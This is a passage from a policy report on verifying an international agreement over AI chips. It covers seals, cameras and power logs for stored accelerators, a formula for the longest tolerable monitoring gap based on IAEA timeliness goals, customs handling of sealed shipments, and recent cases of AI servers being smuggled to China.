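Some researchers would build much of the monitoring into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes accelerators with an added security processor that could produce verifiable evidence of what the accelerator had done. These devices could log when they were switched on or off. Aarne and Petrie want the log mainly for chips in use, whose owners would have to explain any period without power because someone might have tampered with the chips during that time.

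The same log would be useful in storage, where the chips should be off and any period with power would need explaining. The best argument for built-in checks on stored chips is that the log would travel with the chip and could support the claim that the chip had not been used, even after every seal and camera had failed.

Another argument is that inspections can only be so thorough. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) favours hardware that resists tampering, partly because it reduces the need to trust everyone with physical access. One design protects a device even when the power is off. The device derives an encryption key from measurements of its enclosure, so cutting into the enclosure changes the measurements and the device can no longer recover the key.

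*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, instead treats physical security, including guards, access controls and inspection, as a prerequisite, and never relies on seals, fingerprints or built-in keys as the only defence. It assumes that a state should not trust any processor it did not make itself, even after inspection. According to the draft, it is also doubtful that anyone will soon be able to guarantee detecting tampering by a highly capable state without physically guarding the hardware.

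Timing favours physical custody as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the built-in mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak against an adversary because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think built-in features could eventually give the smallest margins of error. But they point to unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers, and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

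For chips in storage, inspectors should rely mainly on physical custody for now, because it works on existing accelerators, even when they have no power. Aarne and Petrie would not treat their own enclosure as perfectly tamper-proof at first and would have inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. Ansari argues that the right standard is reliable evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspection, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. Well-designed seals and cameras have a reasonable chance of meeting that standard. If later accelerators come with a trustworthy power log, inspectors should read it at the baseline and again whenever they open a crate.

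### A plan for the example store

The example store has five rooms. Each room contains ten steel racks bolted to the floor, and each rack holds 25 crates containing 200 accelerators in total. A fibre-optic loop runs through the locks on each rack and ends in an active seal, so nobody can remove or open a crate without breaking the loop. The quantities below are design choices for this example and do not come from any treaty.

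| Layer | Quantity | What it records | What inspectors can use if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive seal on each crate | 1,250 | Whether anyone has opened the crate | Rack seal and room cameras |
| Active seal on each rack | 50 | When anyone opened the loop around 25 crates | Crate seals and room cameras |
| Active seal on each room door | 5 | When anyone entered | Room cameras and rack seals |
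| Cameras, two in each room | 10 | Who entered and what they moved | The other camera, then the seals |
| Cameras at the loading bay | 2 | What entered and left the building | Handover log and crate seals |
| Sealed electricity meter | 1 | Power drawn by the whole building | Crate and rack seals |
| Handover log | 1 | Who was responsible for each crate, and when | Seal numbers and loading bay footage |

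The two cameras in a room have separate power supplies and network connections. All electronic devices sign their data, send a health report every hour and keep a backup in the building, in a cabinet sealed by the monitoring body.

The electricity meter supports the claim that the chips were not used. A server with eight H100s draws several kilowatts under heavy load, far more than a few cameras, so a low and steady reading is evidence that nobody ran many servers in the building, even during a gap in the video. The meter would not help if someone took the servers elsewhere, so the seals and the loading bay cameras have to cover removal.

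For a shipment, staff move all 25 crates from one rack into one container. The crates keep their passive seals, and the container has an active seal, a battery-powered camera and a tracker. If the container seal fails and the camera footage cannot fill the gap in the record, inspectors can examine the 25 crate seals and need to open only the crates whose seals or walls are damaged.

The equipment would cost little compared with the chips. In June 2025 the IAEA's equipment register listed about 55,600 items, bought for over €259 million, or roughly €4,700 each. At that average, the 68 electronic devices in the table would cost about €320,000, or around 0.1 per cent of the price of the accelerators. This is only a rough estimate, because the register includes laboratory and computer equipment, and it excludes the cost of the passive seals, the racks and the inspectors' wages. But it is far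 below the 1 per cent that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets as the ideal limit on the cost of adding verification equipment to existing hardware.

No arrangement of this kind can keep working if the holding state orders all the equipment out. The monitoring body would still have every image and seal record up to the last transmission. If the state left the passive seals on the crates, inspectors could also tell when they returned which crates had been opened, though not when.

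## Setting the longest tolerable gap in monitoring

After a gap in monitoring, a seal can show inspectors that someone opened a crate, but by the time they check it, a state may have finished training a model on the chips. The monitoring body therefore needs to limit how long a store can go unobserved, so that it would discover a theft while it could still act. The IAEA's timeliness goals set similar limits for nuclear material. Most of the reasoning behind those goals also applies to chips, although the specific time limits do not.

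### How the IAEA arrived at its goals

The standard safeguards agreement aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither term. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for both in 1977. The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

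The significant quantity is the amount of material that matters, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Every such figure allows for the material a state would lose during manufacture. The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. These estimates are pessimistic because, according to the agency's 2022 glossary, they assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. They leave out the time for transport and final assembly.

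The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary states that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The detection-time goals that IAEA (2014) lists in a report to its Board are rounder numbers than the conversion times.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
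| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA still uses the one-month goal. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) says that at the end of July 2025, about seven weeks after inspectors last visited the enrichment plants, the agency reminded Iran of the goal and told it that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue.

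Cochran thinks the one-month goal is too long. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so he accepts the figure of 7 to 10 days and is puzzled that the goal is a month. But he also argues that the goal is too short for diplomacy, because within a month the agency's staff could not finish a report to the Board and the Board could not take the matter to the UN Security Council.

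Both complaints are fair, and both arise because the IAEA bases its goals on how long a state would need to make bomb parts and leaves out how long other governments would need to stop it. If the state needs ten days and other governments need a month, inspections can't prevent the bomb, however frequent they are. They can only deter the state by making it likely to be caught. A rule for chips should include the response time from the start.

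### A rule for chips

Suppose that someone empties a store immediately after the last good check. The monitoring body discovers the theft when the gap ends, and then needs time to respond. Meanwhile, the thief needs time to get the chips running and more time to do a harmful amount of computation. The response succeeds only if the gap and the response together are no longer than the preparation and the harmful use together. Rearranging this gives the rule:

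*longest tolerable gap = preparation time + time of harmful use − response time*

The rule extends the nuclear reasoning and does not come from any treaty. The gap starts when the monitoring body last had evidence that the chips were in place. If a camera fails while the seals on the same racks keep reporting, no gap has started. Recordings that stay in the building do not end a gap, because they cannot raise an alarm until someone reads them.

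**Preparation time** covers opening the crates, driving the servers to a data hall, connecting them to power, cooling and a network, and testing them. The monitoring body could estimate it by timing a supervised move of one rack and by asking data-centre operators how long their fastest installations took. The estimate should end when the first large batch of chips starts work, since a thief could use those chips before the rest are ready.

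A monitoring body as pessimistic as the IAEA would assume that the state already has a data hall ready for the chips. The IAEA's 2001 glossary allows longer timeliness goals for a state once the agency has concluded that it has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. A monitoring body could likewise allow a longer gap for a state that it believes has no hidden data hall, but it would be hard to be sure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of how states could enforce AI agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hall for the whole example store would be at that limit, and two halls with half the chips each would be below it.

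**Time of harmful use** is a division:

*time of harmful use = computation limit ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)*

The computation limit is the amount of training that the agreement forbids, in FLOP. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. The monitoring body can take the peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications and the utilisation from published training runs. If one power cut or one government order could interrupt monitoring at several stores at once, the number of chips should include those in all of them, because distributed training could combine them.

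**Response time** runs from the discovery of the loss until the computation stops. The monitoring body must confirm that the alarm is real and report it, and then governments must decide what to do, find the chips and shut them down. Exercises could measure the early steps, but the only evidence about the later ones comes from past crises, and it is discouraging. After the incident at Karaj, the IAEA waited eight weeks just to see its own cameras. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance how they will respond to an unexplained loss. If the agreement gives a state a cure period to repair a lapse, that period also counts as response time, unless other governments can act before it ends.

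### The calculation for the example store

If each of the 10,000 accelerators has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, the chips together perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds (2.9 days), 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in 289 days.

If it takes 14 days to move and install the chips and 14 days to respond, the longest tolerable gap for a limit of 10^24 FLOP is 14 + 2.9 − 14, or about 3 days. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it is about 29 days.

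The two 14-day figures are assumptions, and they cancel only because they are equal. If the response took eight weeks, as the first step did at Karaj, the result for a 10^25 limit would be 14 + 29 − 56, or minus 13 days. A negative result means the response would come too late even if the monitoring body noticed the theft immediately, so checking more often would not help. The parties would have to speed up the response, keep fewer chips in one place, or make the chips slower to install, for example by storing the network equipment in another country.

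Another option is to destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their agreement leaves too little warning, because a state that still has its chips could abandon the agreement and start training quickly. They accept that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and their supply chain no longer existed. They keep the chips anyway, mainly so that people can go on using existing AI models, and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement. That argument for keeping chips is weaker when they are in crates and nobody is using them. If a store has a negative tolerable gap and nobody expects to need its chips, dismantling them is reasonable.

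The chips could also run faster than assumed. Scher and colleagues estimate training costs using 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so under those assumptions the example store would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A cautious monitoring body would use the faster speed.

### Chips that come back

The rule above deals with permanent removal, where the crates are still missing when the gap ends. A state could instead use the chips and return them before anyone looks. Response time then drops out of the calculation, because nobody knows that there is anything to respond to. To leave no room for secret use, the gap must be no longer than the round trip:

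*longest gap with no room for use = preparation time + return time*

Return time covers dismantling the servers, driving them back, repacking them and replacing the seals with convincing copies. If this also takes 14 days, the limit is 28 days, regardless of how much computation the agreement allows.

This makes no difference with a computation limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the 3-day limit for removal is much shorter. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, however, the removal rule would tolerate a gap of 289 days, in which a state could move the chips, run them for 261 days and put them back. The chips would have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit. But engineers can save a training run and resume it later, so a second such gap would take the same model's training well past 10^26 FLOP. The monitoring body should therefore apply whichever of the two limits is shorter.

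The two limits also depend on different evidence. An intact passive seal can rule out temporary use during a gap of any length, if nobody has defeated it. It doesn't speed up the discovery of a removal, because it sends no signal. A store with excellent passive seals and no working data link could probably exceed the 28-day limit for temporary use safely, but not the 3-day limit for removal.

A state could also run the servers inside the warehouse, which would cut the preparation and return times to perhaps a day each. The simplest defence is to limit the building's electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt for each H100, including cooling, so running the whole store would take about 10 megawatts. A building with a 100-kilowatt connection could run about 100 chips, which would need 289 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The state could bring in generators, but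 it would have to get them past the cameras.

### What lengthens or shortens the gap

The time of harmful use is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days at the assumed speed, whether 10,000 chips work for three days or 1,000 for a month. Uranium differs because a bomb requires a minimum quantity. The following table keeps the response time at 14 days and changes one or two of the other assumptions at a time. A ready data hall cuts both preparation and return to 4 days, and the newer chips are two and a half times as fast.

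| Store | Removal, 10^24 limit | Removal, 10^25 limit | Temporary use, any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example store, 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 28 days |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 289 days | 28 days |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 28 days |
| Example store, ready data hall | None | 19 days | 8 days |
| Example store, newer chips | 28 hours | 12 days | 28 days |
| Example store, ready data hall and newer chips | None | 38 hours | 8 days |

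A ready data hall shortens the tolerable gap the most. Under a 10^24 limit it makes the gap negative, and under a 10^25 limit it makes temporary use the greater worry. A 19-day gap would leave the state 11 days of computing after allowing for moving the chips there and back. A monitoring body should therefore find out as much as it can about nearby buildings with large electricity supplies before it spends money on checking a store more often.

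Splitting a large store into small ones lengthens the tolerable gap only if the small stores do not lose monitoring at the same time. Ten stores of 1,000 chips on one power grid, under one ministry, should have the same tolerable gap as a single store of 10,000.

Undeclared chips limit what this monitoring can achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which imply that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no known owner. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days without using any of the stored chips.

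### The limits in treaty proposals

The 10^22 FLOP threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for training is too low to use in the rule. The example store would reach it in 42 minutes, so the time it takes to install the chips is the only real protection against unapproved runs of that size. Their limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities fits better with their ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, because 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

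The 10^24 FLOP figure is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The chips in the example store could complete either training run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revisit the limits. A tenfold increase would lengthen the interval from a demanding 3 days to a comfortable month, but it would also permit the training of models well beyond those two, so making inspectors' work easier is a poor reason to choose it.

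Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals to see what happens as such limits fall. They concluded that the search for hidden data centres fails first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. They expect monitoring of declared chips to hold up better, since inspectors watch each chip individually. In their view, a lower limit would make this monitoring more expensive but would not defeat it. This is too optimistic for chips in storage. Inspectors could still watch every crate under a lower limit, but a thief would need less time, and if the limit fell far enough, the response would come too late.

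### Why a fixed interval goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose an agreement sets its limit at 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much computation are dangerous. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a state could train an equally dangerous model a year later with a third of the computation. For the example store, the tolerable gap for removal would fall from 29 days to about 10 after one year and about 3 after two.

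Because that rate comes from a 2024 estimate, a monitoring body should also test a faster one. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, the gap would shrink to 5 days after one year and to 19 hours after two. A single discovery could also shorten it sharply at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the gap from 29 days to 4. Partly for this reason, they propose restricting AI research, which, if it worked, would keep the chosen gap valid for longer.

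Stored chips have one advantage here, which is that they do not get faster. Unless new chips arrive, only better algorithms shorten the interval.

An agreement should therefore contain the rule and leave the number of days to a technical body, which would recalculate it at least once a year and after any major advance. The body should choose an interval that will still be short enough on the last day of each period. If it expects a threefold improvement over the coming year, for example, it should start the year with an interval of 10 days instead of 29.

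### Cost and false alarms

A three-day limit seems unaffordable. If inspectors had to visit the example store that often, they would make about 120 visits a year to a single warehouse. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member states keep the IAEA from inspecting as often as even its monthly goal requires.

But the interval limits how long the monitoring body can go without evidence, and most of that evidence can arrive over a data link. The IAEA's 2014 report lists faster access to data and, in some cases, fewer inspections as benefits of remote monitoring. It lists more work at headquarters, the cost of equipment and the burden on the state as drawbacks. The example store already has devices that report every hour, so meeting a 3-day limit adds little to the running cost while the link works.

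The expense comes from preparing for the link to fail. The monitoring body needs someone it trusts close enough to reach the store, examine the seals and report back within three days. For a remote site, this may mean a permanent local office, which several stores could share.

Inspectors should still visit when nothing is wrong, but less often and without warning, so that a thief cannot count on having the whole interval between visits. By 2014 the IAEA had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states.

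Nuclear safeguards experts have argued for decades about whether to put effort into detecting diversions sooner or into detecting smaller ones, and *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a wide range of opinion. The choice is hard for powders and liquids because detecting smaller diversions requires better measurements, which are expensive. Counting chips is cheap, so a monitoring body can spend more of its budget on detecting diversions sooner.

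More frequent checks could also produce more false alarms. When the IAEA tests its measurements statistically, it usually accepts a chance of up to 5 per cent that a test will wrongly indicate missing material. At 5 per cent, a check every three days would produce about six false alarms a year. At a chip store, though, most false alarms would come from faulty equipment. If the store's 68 electronic devices failed once in every thousand readings, reading them all every three days would turn up about eight failures a year, compared with about one for monthly readings. The actual difference would be smaller, because frequent readings mostly reveal the same faults sooner and don't make devices break more often.

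Eight faults a year are manageable if each leads to a repair rather than an accusation. According to the Washington policy institute FDD (2017), the IAEA does not treat a missed inspection goal as evidence of diversion in itself, and a chip agreement should treat faults the same way. A single device that stops reporting only needs to be repaired. If every monitoring layer covering a crate stops reporting, the 3-day countdown begins, and the monitoring body should send someone to the store that day.

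## Keeping a shipment's record intact through customs and transit states

A shipment of chips has to pass through ports and customs offices where officials can legally open it. An officer who cuts a seal to look for drugs can leave the same gap in the custody record as a thief. No current rule exempts a container of AI chips from such searches, so an agreement would have to build on existing customs law and obtain new promises from the states along the route.

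### Where officials can open the container

Suppose the example store sends the contents of one rack to a monitored facility abroad. The 25 sealed crates, holding 200 accelerators, travel in a container with its own seal, camera and tracker. A lorry takes it to a port, and a ship carries it to a hub port in a transit state. There it waits for a second ship to the destination country, where another lorry collects it.

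| Point on the route | Who may lawfully open or hold the container | What the monitoring body may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Export office | The holding state's customs officers, who can compare the goods with the declaration | The container seal, if officers open the doors |
| Port of departure | Customs officers can open it, and the terminal operator holds it until the ship loads | Radio contact while the container is in a stack |
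| At sea | The crew, in an emergency such as a fire | Radio contact for days at a time |
| Hub port | The transit state's customs officers, although the goods are only changing ships | The seal, and all sight of the container if officers move it to a shed |
| Import office | The destination state's customs officers, before they release the goods | The container seal |
| Road to the facility | Police or customs officers who stop the lorry | The seal, and knowledge of who was present |

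The hub port is the greatest concern because the container may wait there for days, and the transit state may have no interest in the chips and no duties under the agreement. Holding the container in a closed shed is worse than opening it on the quay, because there may be nobody outside the customs service who knows what happened in the shed.

### What existing law protects

Customs powers are broad almost everywhere. The main treaty on customs procedures, the revised Kyoto Convention of the World Customs Organization (WCO), puts all goods that enter or leave a territory under customs control, whether or not they are subject to duty. Under the SAFE Framework, the WCO's voluntary security standards, customs officers should also be able to inspect cargo that is only passing through, including cargo that stays on board a ship.

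The TIR Convention (from the French for international road transport) is the best existing protection for sealed cargo. States concluded it in 1975 and have amended it since. The original text, in the United Nations' *Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods* (1978), sets up a system of guaranteed transit. Customs officers at the start of the journey check the goods against a manifest and seal the container, or check seals that authorised people have applied on their behalf. The container then travels with a carnet, a booklet of vouchers for the customs offices along the route.

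Those offices normally accept intact customs seals from other member states without examining the goods. They may examine the goods in exceptional cases, particularly when they suspect an irregularity, and must then record the check and any new seals on the carnet. They can also add seals, prescribe a route and set a time limit for crossing their territory, which would help a monitoring body notice a late container. Under the rules for road vehicles reproduced in *Annex 1 Specimen TIR Carnet* (2020), nobody should be able to remove goods from the load compartment or add any without breaking the seal or leaving obvious traces, a standard close to the IAEA's idea of a sealing system.

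A chip shipment could use this system today as ordinary freight. The goods must stay in the same vehicle or container, and at least part of the journey must be by road, so the example route would qualify. The system would also divide the custody record into useful stages. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 28 May 2009* (2009) reproduces a version of the rules in which each member state's part of the journey is a separate "TIR operation" that runs from one customs office to another.

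But the convention protects customs revenue, which limits its value for chips. If goods go missing, a guaranteeing association promises to pay the duties and taxes, up to a maximum that each state sets. It does not promise to find the goods, and payment would not undo the training of a forbidden model. The timetable is also far too slow. In the 1975 text published by the United Nations, authorities have a year to notify the association that a carnet is still open, and must then wait at least three months before claiming payment.

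The convention protects customs seals, which would not normally include a monitoring body's own. However, its wording seems to allow the customs office where the journey starts to authorise the monitoring body's inspectors to apply the customs seal themselves. Protection also stops at the border of a state that has not joined. The journey can resume under the same carnet after crossing that state if the seals are intact, but the convention does not restrict what officials do there.

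Many countries belong to the system, but not all. Norwegian Customs describes it as covering all of Europe and reaching North Africa and the Near and Middle East. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Customs Convention on the International Transport of Goods* also lists Brazil as a party from 30 July 2026.

The WCO's guidance on seals applies to any container and could cover chips without a new treaty. It recommends using high-security seals that meet an international standard, and checking and recording the seal whenever custody changes. If an officer removes a seal for an inspection, a new one should be attached and its number recorded in the cargo documents. However, the guidance is voluntary and is aimed more at thieves and smugglers than at a state that can copy a commercial seal.

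The IAEA has much stronger protection for its own property. A 1959 agreement on its privileges and immunities makes that property immune from search and confiscation in states that accept the agreement, and exempts articles the agency moves for official use from customs restrictions. These protections cover cameras and seals, and should cover samples that inspectors send to the agency's laboratories, although carriers must still follow the safety rules for radioactive material.

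This immunity wouldn't automatically apply to a new inspectorate for chips, and copying it into a chip agreement would solve only part of the problem. The monitoring body would own the seal and the camera, but the holding state or a company would still own the chips. A customs officer could have the right to examine the goods behind the seal without having the right to touch the seal itself. An agreement would have to settle that conflict explicitly.

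Even nuclear material that the IAEA monitors has no general exemption from customs checks. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state must notify the agency before it exports a large enough quantity, so that inspectors can identify and seal the material. The agency may not delay the shipment, and a state does not become responsible for nuclear material merely because the material crosses its territory. A chip agreement should require the same notice but allow inspectors to delay a shipment, because they have no baseline for later checks if a container leaves without a verified seal.

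### How long each kind of interference takes

The damage an opening can do depends largely on how long it lasts. The times below are rough estimates for the 25 crates, and a monitoring body should replace them with results from its own trials.

| Interference | Time needed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying identifying data | Minutes | A camera and a clear view of the seals and labels |
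| Removing the chips | One to two hours | A forklift and another lorry |
| Substituting lookalikes | Two to four hours | Dummies and copied seals, prepared in advance |
| Altering hardware | Under an hour for one server, days for all 25 | Specialists, tools and sometimes electrical power |

Copying is the hardest threat to prevent, because a customs officer who photographs a crate may be doing their job properly. The photos could later help someone forge a seal or put the right serial numbers on dummy chips. The shipping documents should therefore list crate numbers but not the chips' serial numbers, and the baseline reference fingerprints should never travel with the shipment.

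Removing chips is quick but easy to discover when someone next opens or weighs the container. Replacing them takes longer and can go unnoticed until an inspector checks the chips' identity.

An attacker may gain from altering one server, even if altering all of them would take too long. Aarne and Petrie point out that evading limits on AI development would require compromising many devices, whereas stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one. A server altered at a port could later run such a model in the monitored facility. Inspectors should therefore test the servers for alteration after an unwatched hold of even an hour, although a count would be enough to rule out simple theft.

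The risk of illegal training is smaller for a single container. Its 200 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the shorter limit for temporary use would apply. That limit is 28 days, or 8 if the transit state has a data hall ready, and a two-day customs hold would be well within both.

The tolerable gap is shorter if many containers travel together. Moving the whole store would take 50 containers, and if all of them waited in the same port, the tolerable gap would be 3 days again. If only ten waited there, it would be about two weeks. The monitoring body should therefore limit how many chips are in any one transit state at a time, and release the next batch only after the previous one has arrived safely.

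### Two cases in which the paperwork and the servers parted

Recent smuggling cases show how people can keep convincing records of goods that are already gone. The largest case involves servers from a US maker widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. According to the indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, whose records named it as the final user.

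After that delivery, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while the documents still listed them in the buyer's warehouses. To support the documents, the defendants allegedly filled those warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025. In December, on the eve of an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, a surveillance camera filmed people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

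Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor accused of staging that display, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large.

Smugglers don't always need dummies. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes an earlier smuggler who installed 2,400 real chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China.

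Customs supervision of a shipment ends when the goods reach their declared destination, so better customs seals would not have prevented either scheme. Under a chip agreement, the crates would have to stay sealed until the monitoring body's own inspectors opened them at the receiving facility. The inspectors would also have to identify the chips by something harder to transfer to other hardware than a sticker.

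Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accused allegedly falsified paperwork before the shipment to show that the servers would stay in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the seller required buyers to be approved and to promise not to re-export, and an order of eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection. The buyer allegedly obtained approval, declared itself the final user and ordered through a distributor.

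Seventy-four of the servers reached China. According to prosecutors cited in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs intercepted the other 56, whose declared destination was Japan. Customs stopped 43 per cent of the servers, and those it missed would have filled about three containers in the example. Prosecutors also accuse an Nvidia manager of authorising the release of the goods, so a signature from inside the supply chain is not enough to show where a server will go.

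### Choices for the agreement

Routing shipments around states that have not joined the agreement would avoid the least predictable officials. A direct cargo flight could avoid stops in transit states. If each packed server weighs about 170 kilograms, the 25 crates weigh a little over four tonnes. At an assumed $10 per kilogram, the flight would cost about $43,000, or 0.7 per cent of the roughly $6 million that the chips would have cost in 2025. A longer sea route might cost less but would keep the chips in transit longer. Storms and breakdowns can still force a ship or an aircraft to make an unplanned stop in another country. A state that has joined the agreement may also be the one that wants the chips.

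National export rules can also close a route or delay a shipment. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. A shipment from the United States to a monitored facility in one of those countries might need a licence or an exemption before leaving.

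With advance clearance, customs officers in the transit state would review the shipment and raise any objections before it left the warehouse. The monitoring body would send them a signed description of the contents, the container's seal number and the expected arrival time. This would mainly take staff time, and it should prevent many routine container openings. However, more people would know when valuable cargo was due, and customs officers could still change their minds on the day it arrived.

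The monitoring body can reduce the first of those risks by withholding some details. Aarne and Petrie suggest assigning newly made devices to customers at random, so nobody could direct a compromised batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors could also assign crates to containers at random shortly before departure. An official at the hub port would then have little time to prepare dummies with matching numbers.

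Scanning lets customs officers look for hidden goods without breaking a seal. Many large ports already have X-ray machines for containers, so scanning there may add only a fee and a short delay, but a port without one would need an expensive installation. However, a good replica may look like a real server in an X-ray image, and the image cannot show altered firmware. Scanning works better if inspectors also scan the container when they load it, because customs officers can then compare the two images, though different machines may produce different images of the same crate.

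If officers still want to open the container, a representative of the monitoring body should be present. Under the revised Kyoto Convention, customs should normally grant a declarant's request to attend an examination, and an agreement could extend this to inspectors. Keeping an inspector near every port would be expensive. But if customs opened one container in ten, moving the whole example store would involve only five openings. One inspector at the hub port could probably attend all five if the shipments were staggered. A port with little traffic could use a local agent or a video link. Avellar considers remote video cheaper than an on-site inspection but easier to stage or fake, including with AI-generated footage. A video link could therefore reasonably supplement the container's own camera, but it would be a poor replacement for a person.

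A person assigned to witness a container's opening can be deceived or distracted, and an agreement should not require firefighters to wait for a witness. When someone opens a container without a witness, the monitoring body should collect the internal camera's recording before the container moves on.

No matter who opens the container, someone must reseal it immediately and log both seal numbers, the reason for the opening, how long it lasted and who was present. A replacement seal costs very little. The cut seal should go to the monitoring body as evidence. The new seal protects the container only from the time it is attached, so it can't show what happened while the doors were open.

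If customs officers both cut and replaced the container seal, they would also break the IAEA's rule that an operator may apply seals or remove them but not both. The simplest solution is for the customs officer to cut the container seal and the witness to apply the new one. The crate seals inside should stay intact unless the officer has a specific reason to look in a crate, and even then only an inspector should cut them.

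### Should customs give up the right to open sealed cargo?

Customs authorities would have good reasons to refuse an exemption. A container that no officer may open could easily be used to hide drugs, weapons or undeclared chips. A dishonest holding state could load an undeclared crate alongside the 25 on its list. The transit state would bear the consequences of a fire or a smuggling scandal on its territory, and other shippers would soon ask for the same exemption. The TIR Convention's drafters evidently had similar concerns, since they kept the power to examine sealed goods "to prevent abuses".

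Smuggling cases support this position. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes an investigation in which workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN. The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Federal authorities detained some of the equipment, and one defendant allegedly joined discussions about a false story to get it released. Officers who had to accept the label and the paperwork could not have discovered the deception.

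A verified shipment gives customs officers better information than ordinary freight does. An independent inspector has seen the contents, watched the loading and signed the list, whereas most declarations rest on the shipper's word. This is a good reason to open these containers less often, but not to exempt them completely, because inspectors can make mistakes or take bribes. An occasional customs search also helps the monitoring body by giving a second set of officials the chance to find a dummy or an extra crate.

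An agreement should therefore let customs officers open the container, but only under observation except in an emergency. Some states will object that even this gives a foreign inspector a say in how they police their own borders. If a state refuses, as it is entitled to, the monitoring body should send the chips by another route or leave them in storage.

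## Deciding whether a failed camera, broken seal or missed handover is a break

In a store with dozens of monitoring devices, at least one will often be out of order, and most failures will not matter. A gap is any period in which at least one monitoring layer gave no usable information. It becomes a break only if no remaining layer can rule out access to the chips. Before anything fails, the monitoring body and the holding state should agree on a test for whether a gap is a break, because afterwards each will prefer the definition that suits it.

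### What an anomaly means to the IAEA

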